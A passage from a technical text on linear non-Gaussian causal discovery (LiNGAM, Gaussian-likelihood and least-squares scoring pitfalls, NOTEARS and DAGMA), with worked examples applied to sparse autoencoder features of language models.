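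DirectLiNGAM can also use prior knowledge about which variables cannot influence which others. When Shimizu and colleagues supplied half of these relations, the largest sparse problem took 7.5 hours instead of 19.9, with similar accuracy. For features from different layers of a network, the order of the layers already provides much of this knowledge.

### How many observations are enough

Both algorithms rely on departures from Gaussian shape, which are harder to estimate than means or correlations. For Gaussian data with n observations, the standard error of the sample excess kurtosis is about √(24/n), which is 0.28 at n = 300 and 0.005 at n = 1,000,000. So with 300 observations, a true excess kurtosis of 0.3 is hard to tell from zero.

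The formula is too optimistic for heavy-tailed data. For a symmetric variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the standard error is about

√( (μ₈ − 4μ₄μ₆ + 4μ₄³ − μ₄²) / n )

where μₖ is the average of the kth power. For a Gaussian the bracket comes to 24. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, it comes to 1,188, mostly because the eighth moment is 2,520 instead of 105. The standard error at n = 300 is then about 2, for a true excess kurtosis of 3.

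The sample size needed to find a direction also depends on the strength of the relation. Suppose two variables have a correlation of 0.1 and the analyst compares their cross-cumulants, as in the previous section. If the cause is the three-valued variable from that section, which has an excess kurtosis of 6, about 500 independent observations put the expected result two standard errors from zero. A cause with an excess kurtosis of 0.1 requires roughly half a million.

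Sparse features are strongly non-Gaussian, but they supply few informative observations. A feature active on 1% of inputs fires about three times in 300 examples, and in about one such sample in twenty it doesn't fire at all. If the feature is simply on or off, its true excess kurtosis is 95, but the estimate from 300 examples is 295 if it fires once and 45 if it fires six times. With a million independent examples, it fires about 10,000 times and the estimate is typically off by about 1. Measures that grow more slowly than a fourth power, such as those based on the hyperbolic tangent, are less sensitive to single extreme values, but they can't make up for missing activations.

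Pairs of features are harder still, because independent features rarely fire together. Two that are each active on 1% of inputs fire together, on average, 0.03 times in 300 examples and 100 times in a million. Many SAE features are rarer than that. The larger Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have about 262,000 features, so if 100 of them are active per token, the average feature fires on 0.04% of tokens. Two independent features that fire at that rate would fire together about once in seven million tokens.

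These counts assume independent observations, and tokens from the same document are not independent. If a document is about chess, features related to chess may fire throughout it. For estimating an average, n tokens in documents of m tokens each are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones, where r is the correlation between two tokens of the same document. A million tokens in documents of 1,000, with r = 0.05, are then worth about 20,000. For kurtosis the relevant correlation is between the fourth powers, so the effective sample can differ from one statistic to the next.

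### More variables than observations

Yanashima, Kanamori and Suzuki (2026) proved in *AdaPS-LiNGAM* that DirectLiNGAM also has a hard limit. With n observations, it can place at most n − 1 variables in the causal order before the residuals of all the others become zero. This is because each centred variable is a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and each round places one variable and projects the rest onto a space with one dimension fewer. With 100 observations of 200 variables, at least 101 variables are still unplaced when their residuals become zero.

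Language-model data rarely run into this limit, because tokens are plentiful. But the proof depends on the rank of the data table, and more observations do not always raise it. If someone reads 5,000 features linearly from a residual stream with 2,000 dimensions, the rank is at most 2,000, so the residuals are all zero after at most 2,000 rounds, even with a billion tokens. SAE features avoid this exact degeneracy because the encoder is nonlinear.

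Accuracy declines well before the limit. Yanashima and colleagues simulated sparse graphs with 100 variables and about 100 true arrows. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of drawn arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and equals 1 for a perfect graph. DirectLiNGAM scored 0.978 with 2,000 observations and 0.267 with 100. With 100 observations, its structural Hamming distance from the true graph was 334, where lower is better. A graph with no arrows would have scored about 100.

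An early attempt to do better replaced least squares with ridge regression, which remains defined when there are more predictors than observations. *Learning LiNGAM based on data with more variables than observations* (Shimizu, 2012) tested this on 100 variables with 30 observations. In the median trial, about 10% of the arrows found were real, compared with 1.7% for random guessing. The method could therefore help to choose experiments, but its output is too inaccurate to be read as a causal graph. Finding only the variables without causes is easier, and *Finding Exogenous Variables in Data with Many More Variables than Observations* (2009) reports that it takes far fewer observations than estimating the whole graph.

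Wang and Drton (2018), in *High-Dimensional Causal Discovery Under non-Gaussianity*, proved that full recovery is possible with more variables than observations if no variable has more than a few direct causes. Instead of regressing on all the variables already in the order, their algorithm tries small subsets of them. It tests a candidate cause v of u with

E[vᴷ⁻¹u] E[v²] − E[vᴷ] E[vu]

which is zero if v is the cause and nothing confounds the pair. For the three-valued example of the previous section, with K = 4, it equals 0 in the correct direction and 0.5625 in the wrong one.

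The theorem requires log p to grow more slowly than n^(1/2K), which for K = 4 is the eighth root of n and doubles only with 256 times as much data. The proof also assumes that moments up to the eighth are bounded and that the distributions are log-concave, so their tails are no heavier than exponential. A feature that is exactly zero on most tokens and varies on the rest isn't log-concave, so the published guarantee doesn't cover it, though Wang and Drton say that other assumptions could replace log-concavity.

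Their simulations went up to 2,000 variables with 1,500 observations, and the recovered order improved with size. Yanashima and colleagues got poor results from the same method with 200 variables and 100 observations: only 3.5% of the inferred arrows were correct. They had fewer observations per variable, and they capped direct causes at three per variable, even where the true graph had more.

Their own method goes back to the original data in each round and uses only the predictors it needs. In a chain, the latest variable in the order carries all the information about the earlier ones, so one predictor is enough. On those 200 variables, the method reached an F1 of 0.905 with uniform disturbances and 0.679 with heavier-tailed Laplace ones. On another family of graphs, where each variable had at most three direct causes, its F1 was only 0.445. The number of predictors needed there grows to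 about a quarter of the number of variables, so having few direct causes doesn't by itself make a graph easy to estimate.

Harada and Fujisawa use sparsity differently, estimating the causal order and the coefficients together by maximising the ICA likelihood with a penalty on nonzero entries. Standard ICA requires an exact rotation, which conflicts with setting entries to zero, so they replace that constraint with a second penalty. Their method stayed accurate with 500 variables and 1,000 observations, where DirectLiNGAM became unstable, although these graphs had only 50 or 100 arrows. Its objective still has local minima, especially when the sparsity penalty is large.

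### From hundreds of variables to an SAE dictionary

Neural networks can be run on plenty of tokens, so computing time is a tighter limit than data. In *AcceleratedLiNGAM*, Akinwande and Kolter (2024) found that DirectLiNGAM took 7 hours on a server CPU with 100 variables and a million observations. Finding the causal order took up to 96% of the time. The comparisons within a round don't depend on each other, so a GPU can run them in parallel, and their GPU implementation was up to 32 times faster. It runs the same algorithm, and in their tests it returned the same graphs as the sequential version.

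They then applied it to gene expression in cancer cells, with up to 964 genes and about 75,000 cells. The data included experiments that targeted individual genes, some of which they held out as a test. The average prediction error matched that of a specialised competing method in one of three conditions and was higher in the other two (0.9 against 0.7, and 1.6 against 0.7). LiNGAM can therefore be run on data of this size, but the test gives no evidence that it found better causal structure than the competing method.

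| Work | Variables | Observations | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shimizu and colleagues | 100 | 2,000 | simulated |
| Yanashima and colleagues | 200 | 100 | simulated |
| Harada and Fujisawa | 500 | 1,000 | simulated |
| Akinwande and Kolter | 964 | about 75,000 | gene expression |
| Wang and Drton | 2,000 | 1,500 | simulated |

Akinwande and Kolter state that DirectLiNGAM's computation grows with the cube of the number of variables. If 100 variables and a million tokens take 13 minutes on their GPU, then a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of 16,000 features would take about 100 years, and one of 262,000 about 450,000 years. Split perfectly across a thousand such GPUs, the smaller dictionary would take about five weeks, which is expensive but possible, and the larger one about 450 years.

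An analyst can reduce the computation by first choosing a few hundred features, or by restricting each variable to a short list of plausible neighbours. In simulations by Wang and Drton, such a list also improved accuracy. However, any omitted feature that influences two of the chosen ones becomes a hidden common cause.

### Checking an estimated graph

The bootstrap shows how much a graph depends on the particular sample. The analyst draws n observations from the data with replacement, reruns the whole algorithm, repeats this perhaps 100 times, and counts how often each arrow appears. If X → Y appears in 55 runs and Y → X in 45, the data support a connection but not a direction. The resampling that ICA-LiNGAM uses for pruning keeps the causal order fixed, so it cannot show uncertainty about direction.

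For language-model data, analysts should resample whole documents, because resampling single tokens treats them as independent and makes the estimated causal arrows look more stable than they are. Analysts also need to rerun ICA-LiNGAM on the same data from different starting points, to distinguish instability caused by local optima from instability caused by sampling noise.

An arrow can appear in nearly every bootstrap run and still be wrong. In the earlier example where a hidden variable h sets x = h and y = 0.5h + e, a large enough sample would give x → y in nearly every run, even though x does not cause y. The bootstrap misses this error because it measures sampling error, and a false assumption has the same effect in every resample.

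Testing whether the residuals are independent of one another can reveal false assumptions. The residuals are the estimated disturbances ê = x − B̂x, where B̂ is the estimated coefficient matrix. Plain correlations are no use for this test with many ICA algorithms because, as Shimizu and colleagues note, those algorithms force the correlations to zero. A simple alternative is to correlate the hyperbolic tangent of one disturbance with another disturbance.

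The result of such a test depends heavily on the sample size. If two independent features are each active on 1% of tokens, a sample of 300 tokens has a 97% chance of containing none where both are active. Two features that exclude each other are never active together, so the test can hardly distinguish the two cases. With a million tokens it can, but it will also reject independence because of dependencies too small to affect any arrow. A dictionary of 16,000 features also has 128 million pairs, and at the usual 5% level about 6.4 million of them would fail by chance even if the model were right. Reporting the size of the remaining dependence for each arrow is therefore more informative than counting failed tests.

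## When a Gaussian likelihood prefers the wrong direction

LiNGAM uses the shape of the disturbances' distribution, but many causal discovery methods assume that the disturbances are Gaussian because any regression program can then compute the likelihood. This assumption is still common. For example, *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) verifies the conditions for its likelihood-ratio test on Gaussian regression models. If the disturbances are non-Gaussian, the resulting errors depend mainly on the kind of regression. With linear fits, the method misses directions it could have found. With flexible fits, such as splines or neural networks, it can reverse arrows, and more data strengthens the apparent evidence for the reversed arrows.

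### A score made of residual variances

Take a candidate graph and regress each variable on its direct causes in that graph. Write Vⱼ for the variance of the residual of variable j, which is just the variable's own variance if it has no causes. If the residual r were Gaussian, its log density would be

−½ log(2πVⱼ) − r²/(2Vⱼ)

The average of r² is Vⱼ, so the last term averages to −½ whatever the data look like. Adding up the variables gives the Gaussian score of the graph:

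−½ Σⱼ log Vⱼ + constant

The winning graph is therefore the one with the smallest product of residual variances. The units of measurement don't matter, since rescaling a variable changes the total by the same amount for every graph. (Equal-variance least squares, on which the graph-learning method NOTEARS relies, adds up the variances themselves and lacks this protection.)

For two variables, where x causes y, everything depends on one ratio:

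R = [Var(y) × V(x given y)] / [Var(x) × V(y given x)]

The correct direction has a higher likelihood than the reverse if R is above 1, and a lower one if R is below 1. The average difference in log-likelihood per observation, correct minus reverse, is ½ log R.

### Linear fits miss directions

When all the fits are linear, the residual variances depend only on the covariances, not on the shape of the disturbances. For a pair with correlation ρ, regression in either direction leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance unexplained, so R is exactly 1. For any number of variables, the product of the residual variances in a complete graph, which has an arrow between every two variables, equals the determinant of the covariance matrix, whatever the causal order.

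A graph with fewer arrows matches that value only if the missing arrows aren't needed to fit the data. In the chain X → Y → Z from the first section, with strengths 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 1 × 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.27. The reversed chain and the fork X ← Y → Z also give 0.27. The collider X → Y ← Z gives a higher product, 0.32, because it implies that X and Z are uncorrelated, whereas their correlation is 0.4. A search that maximises the score and breaks ties in favour of fewer arrows is left with the two chains and the fork, which form the Markov equivalence class.

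Schultheiss and Bühlmann (2023), in *On the pitfalls of Gaussian likelihood scoring for causal discovery*, conclude that two standard algorithms, PC and GES, are safe on linear data because they use only the covariances. PC, which researchers have also applied to SAE features, starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes an edge when the two are independent given some set of the others. For Gaussian data, it tests this by checking whether a partial correlation is zero. GES (greedy equivalence search) adds edges as long as a penalised score improves, then removes edges on the same basis. Replacing a Gaussian disturbance with a non-Gaussian one of equal variance leaves every covariance unchanged, so with unlimited data each algorithm returns the same equivalence class in both cases.

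PC and GES miss directions that the data would reveal. *Consistent DAG Selection for Bayesian Causal Discovery under Model Misspecification* (Chaudhuri, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes how many directions the data reveal in linear models where only some disturbances are non-Gaussian. The data can rule out a graph that gives the wrong direct causes for a variable with a non-Gaussian disturbance. Suppose that only X has a non-Gaussian disturbance in the chain X → Y → Z. The fork and the reversed chain both make Y a cause of X, so the data exclude them and identify the whole chain. If only Z has a non-Gaussian disturbance, the data exclude the reversed chain but cannot separate the chain from the fork. PC and GES keep all three graphs in both cases.

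All this assumes faithfulness, which fails in the earlier model where the two effects of X on Z cancel and leave X and Z uncorrelated. The collider X → Y ← Z then fits as well as the true graph and has one fewer arrow, so a Gaussian search selects it and gets the arrow between Y and Z backwards.

### Flexible fits can reverse the arrow

The analyst can replace each linear fit with a regression that can follow any curve. With enough data, such a regression estimates the conditional mean, the average of a variable for each value of its supposed causes. Schultheiss and Bühlmann consider data from a linear acyclic model whose disturbances are independent and have finite variance. They prove that for every order of the variables, right or wrong, the complete graph in that order has a Gaussian score at least as good as that of the true graph. The score is strictly better if any of the conditional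 means in that order is nonlinear.

The proof starts with linear fits, where every complete graph scores the same as the true graph because both products of residual variances equal the determinant of the covariance matrix. It then replaces each linear fit with the conditional mean, which has the smallest mean squared error of any predictor, so no residual variance can rise. This changes nothing in the true order, because the conditional means there are already linear. In a wrong order they are usually nonlinear unless all the disturbances are Gaussian, and each nonlinear one lowers the product.

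In LiNGAM, a residual that still depends on the predictor is evidence against the causal direction being tested. A flexible regression removes the part of that dependence that appears in the residual's average, which improves the Gaussian score.

The three-valued variable from the second section shows the effect. There x is 0 eight times out of nine and otherwise 3 or −3, and y = 0.5x + e with Gaussian e. Linear regression of x on y predicts 0.5y, but the conditional mean of x given y is flatter in the middle and steeper further out. It is about 0.27 instead of 0.5 at y = 1, and about 2.5 instead of 1.5 at y = 3. A nonlinear regression that follows this curve reduces the residual variance from 0.75 to about 0.70. The regression of y on x doesn't improve, because that relationship is already linear, so R falls from 1 to 0.94 and the score favors the wrong direction, y → x. Like a sparse feature,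 x is mostly zero with rare large values.

Schultheiss and Bühlmann work out a case with an exact formula. Let x and e both be uniform between −1 and 1, with y = βx + e. Once y is known, x is uniform on a shorter interval, and the variance of a uniform variable is its squared length divided by 12. Averaging this over y gives, for β of at least 1,

V(x given y) = (2β − 1)/(6β³)

The variance of y is (β² + 1)/3, and x and e each have variance 1/3. With γ for the larger of |β| and 1/|β|, which also covers weaker effects, the ratio is

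r(γ) = (γ² + 1)(2γ − 1)/(2γ³)

| γ | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(γ) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

At γ = 1 the two directions tie, because x and e contribute equally to y and the best guess of x is y/2 (or −y/2 if β is negative). At every other γ, the reverse direction has the higher likelihood. The ratio approaches 1 again when γ is very large, where either the two variables are nearly independent or one is nearly a copy of the other.

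Even a ratio of 0.93 matters because the score sums its effect over all observations. At γ = 3, the wrong direction gains about 0.038 in log-likelihood per observation, so after 1,000 observations its likelihood is typically more than 10¹⁶ times that of the correct direction. A penalty on arrows doesn't help with two variables, since both graphs have one arrow. In larger graphs, the usual penalty grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, while the wrong graph's advantage grows in proportion to the sample size.

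Asymmetric disturbances make the problem worse. With a Gaussian cause and a uniform disturbance, the lowest ratio Schultheiss and Bühlmann find is about 0.92. The ratios fall further when they replace the uniform disturbance with a centred chi-squared one, which has a long tail on one side. The conditional mean of x is then not monotone in y, so a straight line approximates it badly and the flexible fit improves on the line by more.

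Montagna, Noceti and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery with Score Matching on Additive Models with Arbitrary Noise*, explain the reversal through entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. When entropy is computed from the true distributions, the correct direction has the lower total for cause and residual. In their example, again with a uniform cause x and a uniform disturbance e, the totals are 2.708 for the correct direction and 2.954 for the reverse. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance, so assuming Gaussian distributions overstates both totals, and the error is larger when the variables are further from Gaussian. In the reverse direction, the effect y and the residual each combine x and e, which makes them closer to Gaussian. The assumption adds 0.353 to the correct direction's total but only 0.089 to the reverse's. The totals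 become 3.061 and 3.043, so the Gaussian likelihood prefers the reverse direction.

### When the true relation is curved

The theorem applies when the true relation is linear. If the relation is nonlinear and the disturbances are Gaussian, the Gaussian score generally identifies the correct direction. If the disturbances are non-Gaussian, it does so only when the nonlinearity is strong enough to outweigh the bias.

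Slight nonlinearity may even increase the advantage of the wrong direction. When Montagna and colleagues changed their example so that y depends on x to the power 1.1, that advantage grew from 0.018 to 0.060. Schultheiss and Bühlmann varied the exponent for a Gaussian cause and a uniform disturbance. For the two stronger effects they tried, most exponents other than 1 gave the correct direction. For the weakest effect, the ratio was lowest at an exponent of about 1.32 rather than at 1, the linear case.

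The correct direction is much easier to identify when the relation both rises and falls. If x is symmetric around 0 and y depends on x², then y carries no information about the sign of x, and the best guess of x from y is always 0. Regressing x on y therefore explains none of the variance in x, and R reduces to Var(y)/Var(e), which is above 1 for any disturbance with finite variance. With a standard Gaussian x and y = x² + e, where e has variance 1, R is 3.

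Two real datasets with known causes show the same contrast. In the first, the day of the year influences temperature. Schultheiss and Bühlmann used April to September, when temperature rises and then falls. The ratio was 1.48, so the Gaussian score gave the right direction, although the days are uniformly distributed. In the second, solar radiation influences temperature. The relation is monotone and nearly linear, and radiation is skewed. The ratio was 0.91, so the score gave the wrong direction, from temperature to radiation. When they used the first 183 days of the year instead of April to September, the ratio for the first dataset was 0.99, so the score was wrong there too.

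### Disturbances that vary in size

One might hope that an even more flexible model would help. Location-scale noise models let the cause change the spread of the effect as well as its average:

y = f(x) + g(x)e

The Gaussian score then replaces the log of the average variance with the average of the log conditional variance. An average of logs is never larger than the log of the average, so this change never worsens a graph's score. If the true disturbance has constant variance, the correct direction's score stays the same, while the reverse direction's score usually improves because the spread of x tends to change with y.

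In the uniform example with β = 1, where the directions previously tied, knowing y restricts x to an interval of length 2 − |y|. Averaging the log variance over y lowers the ratio to 2/e, or about 0.74 (where e is 2.718…). No other method could do better here without narrowing the model, because, as Schultheiss and Bühlmann note, the reverse direction is also a valid location-scale model, with a uniform disturbance whose range depends on y.

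The problem also arises when the true model is a location-scale model. In *Cause-Effect Inference in Location-Scale Noise Models*, Sun and Schulte (2023) generated datasets of 10,000 observations and compared the two causal directions using a Gaussian likelihood. When the disturbances were Gaussian, the comparison gave the correct direction every time. When they were uniform and scaled up so that y varied more given x than x did given y, it gave the correct direction in 10% of datasets. Lower conditional variance raises a direction's likelihood, and when the likelihood is misspecified, nothing reliably offsets this. Sun and Schulte estimate that about 40% of the datasets in the Tübingen collection, a standard set of real cause-effect pairs, have this misleading pattern of variances.

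### Methods that make weaker assumptions about noise

If the true model is linear, one can keep the linear fits and change the likelihood. Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that every disturbance has a Laplace distribution, so the score depends on the logarithms of mean absolute residuals instead of those of residual variances. This likelihood is usually wrong too, but they prove that it recovers all the directions that the distribution determines for a broad family of symmetric heavy-tailed disturbances, though some cases require faithfulness. Their theorem doesn't cover the three-valued example, but the Laplace likelihood is still higher there for the correct direction, because the product of mean absolute residuals is smaller (0.230, against 0.261 for the reverse).

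With flexible fits, the most common remedy is independence testing, which chooses the direction whose residual depends least on the predictor, as DirectLiNGAM does with linear fits. Sun and Schulte prove why this is more robust in location-scale models. If the regression estimates the conditional mean and standard deviation correctly, the standardised residual is the true disturbance up to a shift and a rescaling, so it is independent of the cause whatever distribution the analyst assumed. In the setting where the likelihood was correct 10% of the time, independence testing was correct every time. Schultheiss and Bühlmann report that it also chose the correct direction in both temperature datasets, although a formal test rejected independence in both directions, a sign that the additive model was too simple.

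Independence tests need more computation, and more data when the Gaussian assumption holds. They also depend on the regression fitting well. Klippert and Marx (2025), in *Skewness-Robust Causal Discovery in Location-Scale Noise Models*, found that skewed disturbances made a location-scale method with a Gaussian likelihood less accurate, even when it chose the direction by testing independence. The wrong likelihood distorted the estimated functions, which left a dependence in the residuals. When they replaced the Gaussian with a skew-normal distribution, which has one extra parameter for asymmetry, selecting by likelihood gave the correct direction in all their simulated skewed pairs. Across 13 established benchmarks, however, selecting by independence was more accurate (85% against 77%).

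Klippert and Marx also found that the Gaussian score can work on skewed data. CAM, which uses this score with flexible additive regressions, stayed accurate on their skewed datasets as long as the spread of the noise was constant. The true relations in those datasets were S-shaped curves and the causes were Gaussian, so the data were further from the linear non-Gaussian case in which the score fails.

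A method may also return no direction. *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery* (2026) tests each direction separately and reports an inconclusive result if the data don't determine which is correct. When the disturbances were only slightly non-Gaussian, its method identified the correct direction in 70% of simulations, compared with 96% for DirectLiNGAM. When they were too close to Gaussian to infer the direction, it mostly returned none, while DirectLiNGAM returned sometimes one direction and sometimes the other.

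**Score matching.** Here "score" has a different meaning: the derivative of the log density of the data with respect to one variable. Write gᵢ for the log density of disturbance i, and fₖ for the function that gives variable k from its causes. The derivative is

∂ log p(x)/∂xᵢ = gᵢ′(eᵢ) − Σₖ (∂fₖ/∂xᵢ) gₖ′(eₖ)

where k runs over the direct effects of xᵢ. For a variable without effects the sum is empty, and the derivative depends only on that variable's own disturbance. If the disturbance is Gaussian, gᵢ′ is a straight line, so differentiating once more gives a constant. An earlier method, SCORE, looks for that constant.

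Montagna and colleagues removed the Gaussian assumption. Their method, NoGAM, regresses each variable on all the others. If a variable has no effects, its residual equals its disturbance and predicts the derivative perfectly. They prove that this perfect prediction is possible for no other variable. The algorithm places the variable with the smallest prediction error last in the causal order, removes it and repeats. In simulations with 10 and 20 variables and 1,000 observations, NoGAM found better orders than SCORE and CAM for all five non-Gaussian disturbances tested. With Gaussian disturbances, the methods performed about equally well.

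SCORE lost less accuracy than one might expect. It picks the variable whose second derivative varies least, and this derivative tends to vary more for variables with more effects, even when the disturbances aren't Gaussian.

NoGAM's guarantee assumes nonlinear relations and disturbances with a density, which excludes a feature that is exactly zero on most tokens. It also requires data without selection bias, as *Causal Discovery Under Hard Selection Bias* (2026) points out. Keeping only the tokens on which some feature fires introduces such a bias. The computation grows with the cube of the number of observations, so using a million tokens is infeasible without approximations. Xi, Dance and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Cause from Effect with Causal Velocity Models*, extend the approach to pairs that fit neither the additive nor the location-scale model. They caution that the derivatives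 are hard to estimate for some distributions, even with two variables.

**Description length.** Another idea is to prefer the direction that allows the shorter description of the data, counting both the fitted curve and the errors around it. Hlaváčková-Schindler and Marsela (2025), in *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes*, propose LCUBE, which fits cubic splines, as a way around the pitfalls of likelihood scores. It had the best results of the methods they compared on the Tübingen pairs. But the code length for the errors is

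(n/2) log(RSS/n)

where n is the number of observations and RSS the sum of squared residuals. This is the Gaussian log-likelihood again, with the sign changed. What differs is the cost of the curve and the treatment of the variables' own distributions, since LCUBE rescales each variable to run from 0 to 1 and ignores the rest of its shape. In the uniform example with β = 3 the rescaling happens to help: the residual variances become 0.005 in the correct direction and 0.008 in the reverse. It also makes the answer depend on the most extreme observations. The accompanying theorem requires little noise and a nonlinear relation, and in the linear case the two directions tie in the limit. So it gives no guarantee for the data that LiNGAM was designed for.

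### Replacing a linear fit with a neural one

A neural network trained to minimise squared error estimates the conditional mean, so the theorem applies to it. Suppose someone takes a linear method with a Gaussian score and replaces each regression with a small network to avoid assuming linearity. If the true relations are linear or nearly linear and the disturbances are non-Gaussian, this change turns a tie between the two directions into a better score for the wrong one. The effect is small when heavy regularisation keeps the network's fit close to a straight line, and larger when the network is better trained.

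Testing whether the residuals are independent of the predictors can reveal the problem. Checking the error on held-out data doesn't, because the reverse network predicts better than a line on new data as well as on the training data.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) tested methods that learn the whole graph by gradient descent. On data with exponential disturbances, these methods were still the best or close to it, for both linear and neural-network relations. But these results are relative to other methods, and even the best method can still reverse some arrows.

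For features from different layers of a language model, fixing the known layer order in advance avoids the problem, because a flexible fit can no longer improve the score by reversing an arrow. Features within one layer have no such order, so a Gaussian score with neural fits could strongly favor one direction only because of the shapes of the two distributions.

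## When least-squares scores follow the scale of the variables

Unlike the Gaussian score, least squares adds up the residual variances without taking logarithms, so it depends on the units of measurement. Multiplying a variable by 10 multiplies its residual variance by 100, which can change the best-scoring graph. This error comes from the scale of the variables, so it affects Gaussian and non-Gaussian data alike. It matters for network features because popular methods for learning large graphs use least squares, and a feature's variance depends heavily on how often it fires.

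### NOTEARS and DAGMA

With more than a few variables, there are too many acyclic graphs to search one by one. NOTEARS, published in 2018, turns the search into a smooth optimisation problem that ordinary gradient software can handle. It looks for a matrix W, in which wᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from variable i to variable j, that minimises

(1/2n) Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

Here xⱼ is the column of n observations of variable j. The first term is the squared error from predicting every variable from its direct causes, and the second is a sparsity penalty, whose strength λ the analyst chooses. Without a further condition the best W would predict each variable from all the others, in both directions at once. NOTEARS therefore requires h(W) = 0, where

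h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d

W∘W is W with every entry squared, exp is the matrix exponential, tr adds up the diagonal and d is the number of variables. The diagonal of (W∘W)ᵏ adds up the products of squared weights along all closed paths of k arrows. The exponential divides these by k! and sums them over every k. None of the terms can be negative, so h is zero only if there is no closed path.

DAGMA, from 2022, keeps the same loss for linear models but uses a different function:

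h(W) = −log det(sI − W∘W) + d log s

with s larger than every eigenvalue of W∘W. This also adds up closed paths, but for s = 1 it divides those of length k by k instead of k!. For two variables with weights of 0.5 in both directions, the functions give nearly the same value, 0.063 and 0.065. For a cycle through ten variables with weights of 0.9, NOTEARS's function gives about 0.0000003 and DAGMA's gives 0.13, so long cycles are much easier for DAGMA to detect. DAGMA is also faster. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* reports average running times of 3 seconds for DAGMA and 36 for NOTEARS with 20 variables.

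Neither method imposes h(W) = 0 from the start. NOTEARS begins with a small penalty on h and raises it in rounds. Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, tracked the weights during this process and found that the first round typically puts arrows in both directions between related variables. The growing penalty then pushes one of the two weights to zero, keeping the arrow that gives the smaller total squared error. At the end, the program deletes all weights below a threshold, often 0.3.

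### The assumption of equal noise variances

If every disturbance is Gaussian with the same variance, the log-likelihood of a graph is a constant minus a multiple of its summed squared residuals, so least squares and maximum likelihood choose the same graph. If the disturbances have different but known variances σⱼ², the likelihood divides each residual variance Vⱼ by the matching noise variance. The quantity to minimise is then

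Σⱼ Vⱼ/σⱼ²

Unweighted least squares is this formula with all the σⱼ² set equal.

Loh and Bühlmann (2013) proved in *High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation* that, with weights that are correct up to a common factor, the true coefficients have a lower score than any other acyclic set of coefficients. This holds whether the noise terms are Gaussian, non-Gaussian or a mix of both. Knowing the ratios of the noise variances can therefore replace LiNGAM's assumption of non-Gaussianity, and makes the direction of even a fully Gaussian chain X → Y → Z identifiable.

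Loh and Bühlmann use matrix algebra, but the determinant rule in the previous section gives a shorter argument. In any acyclic graph, the product of the residual variances is at least the determinant of the covariance matrix, which equals the product of the true noise variances. The product of the d ratios Vⱼ/σⱼ² is therefore at least 1, so their sum is at least d. The sum for the true graph is exactly d, and another graph can match it only if all its ratios are 1. In that case, the first variable in the graph's order has only the variance of its own noise, so it has no causes. The second has only the variance of its own noise once the first is accounted for, and the same holds for each later variable given those before it. The order must therefore be a correct causal order.

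With the wrong weights, least squares can favor a graph with an arrow reversed. In Loh and Bühlmann's example, x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ = −0.5x₁ + e₂, where e₂ has variance 0.25. Lower scores are better, and unweighted least squares gives 1.25 for the true graph and 1 for the reversed one. The correct weights change these scores to 2 and 2.5, which favors the true graph.

For two variables one can say exactly when this happens. Let x₂ = wx₁ + e₂, write γ for σ₁²/σ₂², and measure everything in units where σ₂² = 1. The true graph then has loss γ + 1. The variance of x₂ is V = w²γ + 1, and the reversed graph has loss V + γ/V. The difference, reversed minus true, is

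(V − 1)(V − γ)/V

This is positive only if V is larger than γ, that is, if the effect has more variance than the cause. When γ is above 1, the condition becomes

|w| > √(1 − 1/γ)

with a tie at equality. The threshold is 0.71 for γ = 2, 0.87 for γ = 4 and 0.995 for γ = 100. Xue, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *dotears*, checked the condition on simulated Gaussian data with 3,000 observations per dataset, and NOTEARS recovered the arrow only for weights above the threshold.

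Loh and Bühlmann also give a guarantee for any number of variables d. Unweighted least squares still finds the true graph if the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest is below 1 + ξ/d, where ξ is the gap between the correctly weighted scores of the true graph and its best competitor. This bound is stricter than necessary. For two variables and w = 0.5, it allows a ratio of about 1.03, while the exact condition allows 1.33.

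Correct weights would solve the problem, but they depend on the noise variances, and estimating those requires the graph that the method is trying to find. Xue and colleagues get around this with interventions that cut a variable off from its causes, leaving only its own noise. They assume that intervening shrinks this noise by the same factor for every variable. In their two-variable tests, NOTEARS made almost the same errors as before when they gave it the interventional data but left the loss unweighted.

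### Firing rates decide the arrow

For any two variables with correlation ρ, the loss of the graph x → y is Var(x) + (1 − ρ²)Var(y). Subtracting the loss of y → x leaves

ρ² [Var(x) − Var(y)]

so least squares always draws the arrow from the variable with the smaller variance to the one with the larger.

The effect on sparse features can be illustrated with derived numbers, which do not come from a reported experiment. Suppose feature A fires on 20% of inputs and feature B on 2%, both with value 1 when they fire. A feature that fires with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the variance is 0.16 for A and 0.0196 for B. Suppose also that A causes B, and that B fires on 9% of the inputs where A is on and on 0.25% of the others. Their correlation is then 0.25, close to the maximum of 0.286 that these firing rates allow.

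| Graph | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A → B (true) | 0.0875 | 0.1784 |
| B → A (reversed) | 0.714 | 0.1696 |

The reversed graph scores better by (0.16 − 0.0196) × 0.25² ≈ 0.0088. The margin would be the same if B caused A, or if a third feature caused both, because the calculation uses only the variances and the correlation. Least-squares scoring would draw an arrow from a feature for legal French to a feature for French simply because the legal French feature fires less often.

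The other parts of NOTEARS don't fix this. With the sparsity penalty, an arrow from x to y lowers the objective by (|c| − λ)²/(2Var(x)), where c is the covariance, as long as λ is below |c|. The reduction is still larger when the variable with the smaller variance is treated as the cause. In the example c is 0.014, so any λ above that removes the arrow. The usual threshold of 0.3 makes matters worse, because it would delete the true arrow, whose weight is 0.0875, and keep a reversed arrow fitted without the penalty.

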